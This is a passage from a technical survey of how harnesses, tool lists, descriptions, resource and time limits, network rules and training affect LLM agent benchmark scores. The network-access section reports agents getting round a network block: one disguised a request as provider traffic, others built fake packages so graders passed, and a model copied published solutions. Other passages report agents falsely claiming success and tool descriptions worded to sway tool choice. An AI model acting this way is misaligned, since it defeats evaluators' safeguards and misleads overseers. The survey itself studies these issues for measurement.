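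Some of the differences have less to do with design. The connection to Kimi K3's provider broke during 25 of its 62 Terminal-Bench runs in Pi, and Li and colleagues counted those runs as failures because a sturdier harness might have recovered. They also had to assemble the openJiuwen agent from a framework, and on two of the benchmarks the agent reminded the model how much time was left. Kimi K3 scored highest with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, and these choices may have helped.

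The cost differences were larger than in the coding test. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, and it scored 8 points higher in Pi.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. (This is a different group from the one that made τ-bench.) A program checks the final files and awards partial credit, but gives zero if the agent leaked sensitive data or took a prohibited action. For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

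No harness was best for every model, and some model rankings reversed by a wide margin when the harness changed. Kimi K3, for example, trailed GPT-5.6 Luna by 9.5 points in Claude Code but led it by 2.6 points in OpenCode.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the pairing matters in practice. They chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then used the remaining tasks to compare those choices with a single harness for all models. Choosing separately raised the share of tasks with full marks by about 2.6 points, but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points. Because the comparison used new tasks, pairings that had done well by luck on the first set had no advantage. The gain was probably small because most of the interaction came from a few bad pairings, such as Qwen with Goose and Kimi K3 with Claude Code, and using one good general harness already avoids those.

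The published scores from these tests give the following ratios of harness variance to model variance:

| Test | Models × harnesses | Ratio | Ratio for a narrower set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 × 3 | 7.8 | 3.3 without the minimal harness |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 × 3 | 0.22 | 0.8 without Inkling |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 5 × 4 | 0.96 | |
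| Li and colleagues, ALE-CLI | 5 × 4 | 1.05 | |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 0.12 | 0.6 without the two weakest models |
| Yao and colleagues, Harness-Bench | 10 × 7 | 0.55 | 0.96 without the two small local models |

Li and colleagues' three rows cover the same models and four harnesses, yet the ratio ranges from 0.12 to 1.05. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to the other models on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI but solved few Terminal-Bench tasks, which greatly increased the variance across models. The ratio therefore depends on the tasks as well as the models and harnesses.

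When the models are of similar strength and the harnesses are ones that people use, most of the ratios fall between 0.6 and 1.05. This is some evidence, though not strong, that choosing among such harnesses matters about as much as choosing among such models, or slightly less. Noise adds about equally to both variances, which moves the ratio towards 1. This is a particular concern on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, where the gaps were small and each pairing ran only once. Only the test with a deliberately crude harness gave a ratio well above 1, so these results don't support the claim that the harness usually matters more.

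### A preregistered test on GAIA

Researchers who run many comparisons can easily pick out the striking ones afterwards. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reduced this risk by publishing the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting any data. The test used 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, five models and three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. The harnesses were:

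- ReAct, the simple loop of reasoning and acting
- a planner-actor-rater design, in which the model plans, acts and reviews its own progress in separate roles
- a planner-executor design, in which the model writes a full plan and then carries it out

Starace predicted that, on the easier questions, at least one model would score 10 or more points higher with its best harness than with its worst. The prediction was correct, as the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 23 points. The largest gap in the study was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner-actor-rater design and 56% with ReAct.

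That 28-point gap excludes attempts that hit a software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the test software could not read, mostly with the two harnesses that had a planner. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable because the agent did not cause the fault, but it may overstate the planning harnesses' performance if attempts at harder questions made more web requests and so hit the fault more often. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

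Whether one of the rankings reverses also depends on how the faulty attempts are counted. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 56% to 69% in ReAct. In the planner-actor-rater design, Opus led by 84% to 75% if the faulty attempts are excluded. If they count as failures, Opus's score drops to about 70% and Gemini leads in both harnesses.

Starace's planned test for interaction found strong evidence that the benefit of a harness depends on the model, regardless of how the analysis treated the faulty attempts. It used log-odds, so the 100% limit on scores cannot easily explain the result. The test probably overstates the certainty, because it accounts for some questions being harder than others but not for one model repeatedly succeeding or failing at the same question.

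The ReAct baseline had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so any comparison with ReAct tests the tools and the loop together. The two planning harnesses had the same tools but still suited different models. On the easier questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with the planner-executor design, clearly less than with either other harness. Gemini's three scores on those questions were within 6 points of one another, and on the harder questions the planner-executor design was its best harness, 11 points above the planner-actor-rater design.

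Starace also predicted, wrongly, that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Within the Claude family, this was true on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, excluding faulty attempts. On the harder questions, they were 26, 22 and 28. The gap may therefore shrink only when the questions become easy for the stronger model. GPT-5.5, however, had gaps of only 4 and 6 points at the two levels. Starace departed from the original plan by turning off extended reasoning for every model to save money. With it on, a model that normally plans in its reasoning might gain less from a harness that makes it plan.

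In other tests, weaker models depended more on the harness. On Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (correlation −0.76). Wang and Huang (2026) report an extreme case in *Mingbird*. They built a harness for models small enough to run on a laptop and compared it with three existing ones, using four models and 18 tasks. Their harness averaged 0.886 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model (about two billion parameters), their harness scored 0.821 and the best of the others scored 0.271.

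Most failures in the competing harnesses were tasks that the model abandoned or never tried. One harness made no tool calls in 21 of its 72 runs. Wang and Huang designed their harness for these models and for Windows, whereas the others were designed mainly for large cloud models and Unix systems. The comparison shows how badly a mismatched harness can perform, but it probably exaggerates the benefit of Wang and Huang's harness over another one designed for small models.

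### When a more elaborate harness does not help

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found almost no benefit from using the popular coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex instead of its usual general ones, ReAct and Triframe. Many people had suspected that Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models, would do much better. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one that copies of the model rate highest.

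METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. To see how much chance could affect the comparison, it used bootstrap samples, which simulate repeats of the test by drawing at random from the existing results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

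These results rule out a very large advantage, but they do not show that the harnesses are equal. METR's measurements are coarse enough that it discusses possible improvements in terms of a doubling of the time horizon. To check some of the other explanations, METR rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces. It also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, which barely changed the result.

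The transcripts suggest that the coding harnesses were poorly suited to working without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although no user was there to accept. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and would step in at such points, so the same harnesses might do better with a user present.

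METR did not run both models in all four harnesses, so its main results cannot show an interaction between model and harness. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which may be a sign of such an interaction.

A harness can matter far more in other fields. On SpatialBench, a test of biological data analysis, one model scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% in three harnesses. This result covers only one model, so it does not show whether other models would gain as much.

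### Whether different harnesses give the same ranking

The size of the interaction also varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates it for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its statistical model makes up for some of the missing pairings of models and harnesses by using those that appear on several benchmarks.

Its main measure is inter-harness reliability, which is how closely two harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. With many tasks, it is approximately

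$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)}$$

where α is the model effect and γ the interaction, both in log-odds. The harness effect β does not appear, because it does not change the ranking. A value of 1 means that every harness would give the same ranking, and a value near 0 means that the ranking depends almost entirely on the harness.

The estimates run from 0.151 on the live websites of Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on the research tasks of CORE-Bench Hard. Roughly speaking, the interaction is more than five times as large as the model effect on Online Mind2Web, and about a sixth as large on CORE-Bench Hard. The low estimate fits the earlier finding that Claude models did better in one web harness and OpenAI models in the other. But it is very uncertain because the benchmark has only two harnesses, and its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The interval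 for CORE-Bench Hard, 0.631 to 0.947, lies entirely above that range, so the difference between the benchmarks is probably real, though its size is unclear.

Adding tasks would do little to make a ranking of models more reliable when the unreliability comes from the harness. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, because every new task would run in the same two harnesses. Rankings of complete agents from the same leaderboard data are much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks, because the fit between model and harness is then part of what they are meant to measure.

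In the analysis of all nine benchmarks together, models and harnesses were each about 50% likely to have the larger average effect. However, there was an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which tasks they help with. Two harnesses can therefore have similar average scores but solve different tasks.

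## Experiments that change one tool, interface or limit

Two harnesses can differ in dozens of ways, so a factorial test may show that one suits a model better without showing which part made the difference. To find that part, researchers change one thing and keep the model, the tasks and the rest of the harness the same. If the score then moves by more than chance would explain, the change caused it.

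Many of these tests cover only one or two models, though, which limits what they reveal about the pairing of model and harness. In the earlier notation, replacing harness *h* with a version *h*′ that differs in one part moves the score of model *m* by

$$y_{mh'} - y_{mh} = (\beta_{h'} - \beta_h) + (\gamma_{mh'} - \gamma_{mh})$$

The first bracket is the average effect of the change across models, and the second is the extra effect on this particular model. A test with one model measures only their sum. If researchers test a second model, they can subtract one result from the other, which cancels the average effect and leaves the difference between the two models' extra effects.

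### Long lists of tools

Developers can now connect an agent to thousands of tools, and each tool's schema takes up context. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the schemas of 120 tools for managing private cloud networks came to over 166,000 tokens for some Qwen models, or about 1,400 per tool. With that many tools, Qwen3-MAX needed more than 100 seconds to choose one and write its arguments. As schemas filled more of the context, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

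The evidence is mixed on whether longer tool lists make models less accurate. In *HumanMCP* (2026), which tested small models, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at finding the right tool fell from 98.2% with 10 tools to 92.4% with 50 and 88.2% with 100. But *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 did about equally well with 10 tools and with 128, the most its provider accepts, and *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight decline for three large open-weight models.

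Part of the explanation may be which tools the researchers added. *ToolDreamer* added irrelevant tools at random, and these are usually easier to rule out than tools that resemble the right one. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) gives examples of near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and of tools that are right but premature, such as `update_event` before the agent knows which event to update. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a study of scientific problem-solving, enlarging a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers attribute this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. These can crowd the right tool out of the search results, and the model may pick the wrong one even when both appear.

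A longer context can probably also do harm by itself. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents one large pool of tools for every kind of task, and their performance dropped. Yet on some benchmarks they rarely called a tool from the wrong field (about 5% on SWE-bench and 9% on Terminal-Bench), so the longer context is a likelier cause of the drop than confusion between tools.

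The usual remedy is for the harness to search the full list and show the model only the most promising tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compared a fixed shortlist of five with a list whose length varied by query. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time with the fixed list and 93.1% with the varying one, which was usually shorter. But shortening the list can remove the right tool. On a registry of 3,251 tools, the fixed list contained the right tool for 64.7% of queries and the varying list for 61.9%. On hard queries, where the right tool ranked between 6th and 20th in the search, the varying list included it 16.7% of the time, while the fixed list never could because it held only the top five.

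Whether a shorter tool list helps also depends on the model. *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis, gave models all 100 of its tools, then only those used in a verified solution. Smaller models did better with the shorter list, but larger models did better with all 100, perhaps because the extra tools gave them other ways to reach the answer.

There is a similar split among computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and click like a person. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) added MCP tools that could do some of the same work directly. Over 309 tasks, the tools raised the score of a model that reasons before acting and lowered the score of one that doesn't, each by more than two standard errors. The reasoning model called the tools in only 55 tasks and the other in only 32. The non-reasoning model wrongly reported success in 102 tasks, against 67 for the reasoning model, and invented tool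 names 97 times, though all in two tasks. Because one model gained and the other lost, the interaction between these two models and the tools is larger than the tools' average effect. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that such tools helped most of the models it tested, by varying amounts, so a loss is probably the exception.

### The wording of a description

A model's only information about a tool is its schema, which includes a description written by the tool's developer. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) tested how much the description matters by offering models two copies of the same tool and editing the description of one.

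The order of the tools in the list affected which one GPT-4.1 used. When the two descriptions were identical, it correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every case in both orders, for 516 cases in total.

They then added one sentence to a tool's description, saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 now correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than 7 to 1. The ratio was nearly 8 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Adding "This function is maintained" instead gave the edited copy an advantage of 4.8 to 1 with GPT-4.1 but almost none with Qwen. Crediting the tool to Google also swayed GPT-4.1 but not Qwen.

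These edits barely changed how often GPT-4.1 got the task right, as expected when both copies do the same thing. It used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases when the descriptions were identical and in 78.9% when one was boastful. On a real server, the tool with the most boastful description could be slower, more expensive or less safe than the alternative, and the choice would then affect the outcome. Newer models may be harder to sway, but developers who write descriptions carelessly are still taking a risk. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found repeated tool names in about 73% of the MCP servers it examined, which makes the model even more dependent on the description.

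### Marginal tool utility

Deciding which tools to keep requires some measure of what each one contributes. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose marginal tool utility, which is the change in the chance of success that a single call brings about. For the *i*-th call in a run, α<sub>i</sub>, it is

$$\Delta(\alpha_i) = P(\text{success} \mid \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_i) - P(\text{success} \mid \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{i-1})$$

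At the airline desk, looking up the customer's profile after the payment error has a positive utility, because the profile contains the right payment ID. Looking it up a second time adds nothing. Tool efficiency, η, is the share of a run's *N* calls that have a positive utility:

$$\eta = \frac{\left|\{\alpha_i : \Delta(\alpha_i) > 0\}\right|}{N}$$

Measuring Δ properly would mean restarting the agent many times from just before and just after each call. Iskandar and Gamez avoided these restarts by having another model, GPT-5.4, read the run up to each call and judge whether the call had made success more likely. This gives only the sign of Δ. To score a whole tool, they took the number of useful calls and subtracted the number of other calls.

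They tried this on 25 tasks in which an agent has to diagnose and fix faulty software. Besides its basic coding tools, the agent could read the software's logs, the developers' chat and their tickets. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge rated 52 of 79 log calls useful, for a score of +25, while chat scored −35 and tickets −30. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scores were +5, −17 and −28. If these scores mean anything, removing chat and tickets should do no harm and removing the logs should. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

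| Available sources | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 | 9 |
| Logs only | 9 | 9 |
| None of the three | 6 | 5 |

The results fit the prediction, but the losses are only three and four tasks. The researchers also removed chat and tickets together, so one could have helped slightly while the other did harm. Another flaw is that the score gives every call the same weight. If a tool returns nothing useful nine times and then reveals the exact cause of the fault, it scores −8, even though the agent may have needed it to succeed. The sizes of the scores also don't match the sizes of the losses, since the log tool scored five times as high with GPT-5.3-Codex as with Gemini, yet Gemini lost more tasks without it.

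### Custom commands and plain shells

SWE-agent (Yang and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent demonstration that the interface alone can change what a coding model achieves. It gave the model commands designed for it instead of having it use a terminal as a human programmer would. *tok* (2026), a paper on a text notation for business processes, credits the improvement to concise feedback and guard rails. Guard rails matter because a model that damages a file with a bad edit may spend the rest of its run dealing with the damage.

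Models have since become much better at using a command line, so the same experiment may now have a different result. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with interchangeable parts and used it to run four open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one comparison, models had either separate tools for reading, searching and editing files or only bash, a standard command line. The separate tools helped models that were weak at bash. Models that were good at bash did well with it alone and cost substantially less to run that way, because they could combine several operations in one command.

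So a custom interface can make up for a skill the model lacks, but it loses much of its value once the model learns that skill. However, this comparison changes several things at once, as Fan and colleagues point out. Their file tools block edits to files the model hasn't read and automatically check Python code after each edit. The bash version removes these protections along with the tools.

The planning comparison showed a related pattern. In half of it, the harness made the model keep a written plan and displayed it at every turn. Weaker models solved more tasks with the plan because it kept them working long enough to attempt an edit. For stronger models, the plan mainly reduced unnecessary checking after the edit, which saved money but hardly changed accuracy. A team that measured only success rates would probably conclude that planning no longer matters for strong models and miss the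 saving.

### Calls in ordinary language

Most harnesses require the model to write its calls in JSON, the format of the tool schema shown earlier. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, suspected that writing in this format interferes with the model's choice of tools. In their alternative, the model thinks briefly about the customer's message, then lists every tool and writes yes or no next to each. A simple parser reads the list and runs the chosen tools.

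They compared the two methods on ten models, using 32 invented messages to a music venue's help desk and a mental health service. To pass, a model had to choose exactly the right set of tools, which for some messages was none. Average accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with the list. Every model improved, GPT-5 by about 6 points and Kimi K2 by more than 50.

The gain can't be attributed to the format alone, because the list also puts tool selection in a separate step, tells the model to think first, and forces it to consider every tool. Any of these changes could help with JSON as well. To isolate the format, Johnson and colleagues would need a third version with the same yes-or-no list written in JSON.

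The test also used only tools that take no arguments, so a model just had to name them. This left out what JSON does best, which is passing arguments. An airline agent that answers yes to `cancel_reservation` still needs a structured way to supply the reservation number. The list used fewer tokens (905 per trial, against 1,319), but each trial was a single model call, and the list usually needs a second call to write the reply.

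### Valid calls that achieve nothing

In another small test, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) presented the same information about each tool as either a prose description or a JSON schema, both generated from one specification. A third version combined the schema with detailed error messages that named the faulty field. The agent had to diagnose software faults within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

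Sigdel and Baral sorted the bad calls into three kinds. Some broke the required format, some had the right format but failed when the tool ran, and some ran properly but did nothing to advance the task. These are the averages per run:

| | Prose | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the format | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Ran but did not help | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 |

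The schema cut format errors by almost a third, but the agent solved no tasks in any version. The four step limits average seven, so the totals show that the agent wasted nearly every step with either version. The schema mostly turned malformed calls into valid but useless ones. The detailed error messages made no difference to these averages.

The test shows that counting valid calls is a poor substitute for measuring success, but it is not evidence that schemas don't matter. The only model tested was a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is tiny by current standards and might have failed these eight tasks with any interface. Because the success rate was zero, it can't be used to tell whether one interface is better than another.

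In the file-editing test that the surveys cite, by contrast, a new edit format helped Grok Code Fast 1 a great deal, because the model could often work out the repair. Whether a better format raises the score depends on what the model can do once the format is no longer an obstacle.

Stronger agents also misuse the results of valid calls. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a run in which an agent opened a data file with a tool that returned only the first part, with a warning that the output was incomplete and instructions for reading the rest. The agent ignored the warning and concluded that the file held 49 items, when it held millions. It submitted 49 answers and declared the task complete, with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. A harness that compared the number of answers with the size of the file could have caught this mistake, but a schema could not have.

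### Spare memory

An agent's commands run in a container, a closed environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* showed how much these limits can affect a score. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts to no cap.

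A container has two memory settings: the amount it is guaranteed and the limit at which the system shuts it down. Under strict enforcement the two are equal, so a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well. The official leaderboard's provider allows temporary overuse.

| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | Baseline |
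| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented spurious crashes. This barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the rate of these crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes could therefore explain less than half of that increase. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents using approaches that had been impossible with fewer resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

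A memory limit can favour one LLM over another, as in a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some LLMs begin by installing a standard set of data science packages. If memory is tight, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other LLMs write the mathematics from scratch and need no packages. LLMs that use few resources therefore do better under a tight limit, while a generous limit helps those that can make good use of the extra memory.

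Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for its other models, though the size varied, and did not rigorously test other companies' models. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving them five times the baseline amount raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. The 6-point gap was measured on one benchmark between two extreme settings, so it would be a poor estimate for other tasks.

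### Time limits

Time limits can matter even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although the harnesses ran different sets of models.

They then raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original and compared OpenAI's Codex harness with the reference harness, Terminus-2. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, but most of that gap disappeared with the extra time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly helped these models finish sooner, and had helped only a little with tasks they could not otherwise solve. Speed may also account for most of the leaderboard gaps between these two harnesses for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

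Adding gains measured in separate tests can overestimate their combined effect. For example, a team running GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus-2 might measure the gain from switching to Codex and, separately, the gain from extra time. The sum would overestimate the gain from making both changes by about 25 points, because both fix the same problem.

Smaller open-weight models also solved more tasks when they had more time, but they levelled off below the stronger models. A fast harness still has an advantage for a user who needs an answer in ten minutes.

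Terminal-Bench's maintainers have changed the limits twice in response to such problems. In version 2.1, they raised limits that were too tight, to give the reference solution at least one and a half times the resources it needed. For version 4.0, they adopted Anthropic's approach of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing a setting that no longer affects the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

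Version 4.0 also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, so a change in a model's score since version 3.0 may have nothing to do with the time limit. The maintainers now treat any change in the agent's resources as a new major version, which requires everyone to run their agents again. The generous limit makes the benchmark better at measuring whether an agent can solve a task but worse at measuring how quickly it does so.

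### Budgets for steps, tokens and context

Developers also limit how many tool calls or tokens an agent may use. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks that take several turns, allowed agents 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Agents succeeded more often with 10 calls than with 5, because the limit of 5 had often stopped them before they finished collecting evidence. Raising the limit from 10 to 15 improved success little or not at all. Most of the remaining failures came from how agents connected and reused the evidence, which more calls did not fix.

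*Agent in a Bottle* found something similar with a limit of 5 million tokens. Its agents had to turn one of the underlying model's abilities into a cheap product that could do the same job at scale. Removing the limit helped some agents substantially, but most still fell short of what the model achieved by doing the job directly. The limit could not have been the main problem in 39 of the 60 original runs, because in those the agent stopped on its own.

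A larger tool-call budget helps more if the model knows about it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents on search tasks often stopped improving as their budget grew. A small addition to the harness that showed the model its remaining budget let it use the extra calls better. An experiment that raises the budget without telling the model may therefore underestimate how much a larger budget can help.

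Context size works much like memory. Fan and colleagues limited it to between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and compared five ways of handling a history that outgrows the limit. The simplest ends the run with an error. The others shorten old tool results, summarise earlier steps or do both. At the tightest limits, these methods raised scores considerably, mostly by preventing runs from ending early, and the benefit shrank as the limit rose. One method stored the removed text so that the model could retrieve it, but the models rarely did, and this feature did not improve accuracy.

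### Network access

Programmers ordinarily use the internet, but giving a model access can ruin a benchmark built from public code, because the solutions are online. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, almost a third.

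Some of the 114 may have failed the second time by chance. Another repair of the same benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, gives an idea of how many. Dan and colleagues report that blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the block probably caused most of the 186.

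The 237 successes that survived show that the model had copied solutions to problems it could solve without help, so copying does not prove that a model lacks the ability. But the original score could not distinguish copying from ability.

Blocking the network led some agents to try other routes. Gemini disguised one request for outside code as traffic to its own model provider, but the block stopped that too. In a few other cases, agents that could not download a software package built a fake one. These runs passed when the grader used the agent's own container and failed when Dan and colleagues applied the agent's changes to a clean copy. The researchers therefore had to change the grading as well as the network rule to make the scores trustworthy.

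The effect of such restrictions varies greatly between models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, hid the history of each code repository and allowed network access only for installing packages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this lowered scores by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.5 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5 and 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. If Cursor had tested only Opus 4.6, it might have concluded that the leaks hardly mattered.

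## Training models for tools and fitting harnesses to models

Developers can also improve an agent by training the model to suit its tools. Much of LangChain's parsing code exists to repair malformed tool calls, and a model that has learned the format needs little of it. Training can also move planning and checking from the harness into the model, so the boundary between the two shifts over time. This makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to the agent's performance. If a model learned its skills in one harness, some of its ability may depend on that harness.

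### Three ways to teach a model to use tools

The simplest way to get a model to use tools is prompting. The harness puts tool descriptions, instructions and perhaps a few worked examples into the context, and the model follows them. The airline agent works like this. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the harness has to include the instructions in every request, which uses tokens each time.

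In supervised training, developers collect requests together with the correct tool calls and adjust the model's parameters until it gives those calls a high probability. Getting enough examples is difficult. In Toolformer (2023), Schick and colleagues had the model make its own. The model inserted possible calls to tools such as a calculator or a search engine into ordinary text, and software ran them. They kept a call only if its result made the next words easier for the model to predict, as a calculator's answer does when the sentence goes on to state the same number. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls.

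Models that learn tool use by imitation generalise poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar arguments, according to *MATCH* (2026). *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model that had learned to write "but wait", as a careful reasoner might, and then used an unsuitable tool anyway.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a request, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Some rewards compare each tool call with a reference call. These give detailed feedback, but someone has to supply the reference, and the model loses points for a different call that would have worked equally well. Other rewards depend only on the final result, which leaves the model free to choose its calls but doesn't show which one went wrong.

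Small changes to the reward can affect when a model uses a tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that could crop and zoom into an image. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it much more often, including on questions the model could already answer without it, where a call could only make the answer worse.

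### ToolRL in detail

Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples, each with a reference answer. They split longer conversations into single steps, so each example covered one decision. In a quarter of the examples, they gave the tools and arguments random names, so the models had to rely on the descriptions instead of familiar names.

The reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{m}{m_{\max}} - 3$$

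*R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has all the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The match score *m* counts points for the right tool, argument names and values, and *m*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible match score for that attempt. The total reward therefore ranges from −3 to 4.

Suppose the correct call is `book_reservation` with two arguments, a user ID and a payment ID (the real tool takes more). The call can earn one point for the tool, one for the argument names and one for each value, so *m*<sub>max</sub> is 4. An attempt with only the payment ID wrong earns 3 of the 4 points. Its correctness reward is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, and correct formatting adds 1, for a total of 2.5. A well-formatted call to the wrong tool, with no correct argument names or values, gets −3 + 1 = −2.

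The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward, μ, and divides by the standard deviation, σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose that, in four attempts, a perfect call earns 4, two near misses earn 2.5 each and a call to the wrong tool earns −2. The average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 2.25, so the perfect call gets an advantage of 1, the near misses get 0.33 each and the wrong tool gets −1.67. Training makes the first three more likely and the last one less likely. A reward given only for perfect calls would score the near misses the same as the wrong tool.

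These are the overall scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, which tests whether models choose and write calls correctly:

| Model | Before training | Supervised, same 4,000 examples | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by about 22 points for the largest Qwen model but made no difference for Llama, so the best training method seems to depend on the model. The choice of reward also matters. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, the smallest Qwen model's score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and the model almost stopped recognising when none of the tools was relevant.

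Writing one correct call is also much easier than finishing a job. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the trained 7B model scored 18.1% and the three smaller models scored under 4%. These models are small and old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what leading models can do, but the gap between single calls and whole jobs is a reason to be cautious about rewarding single calls.

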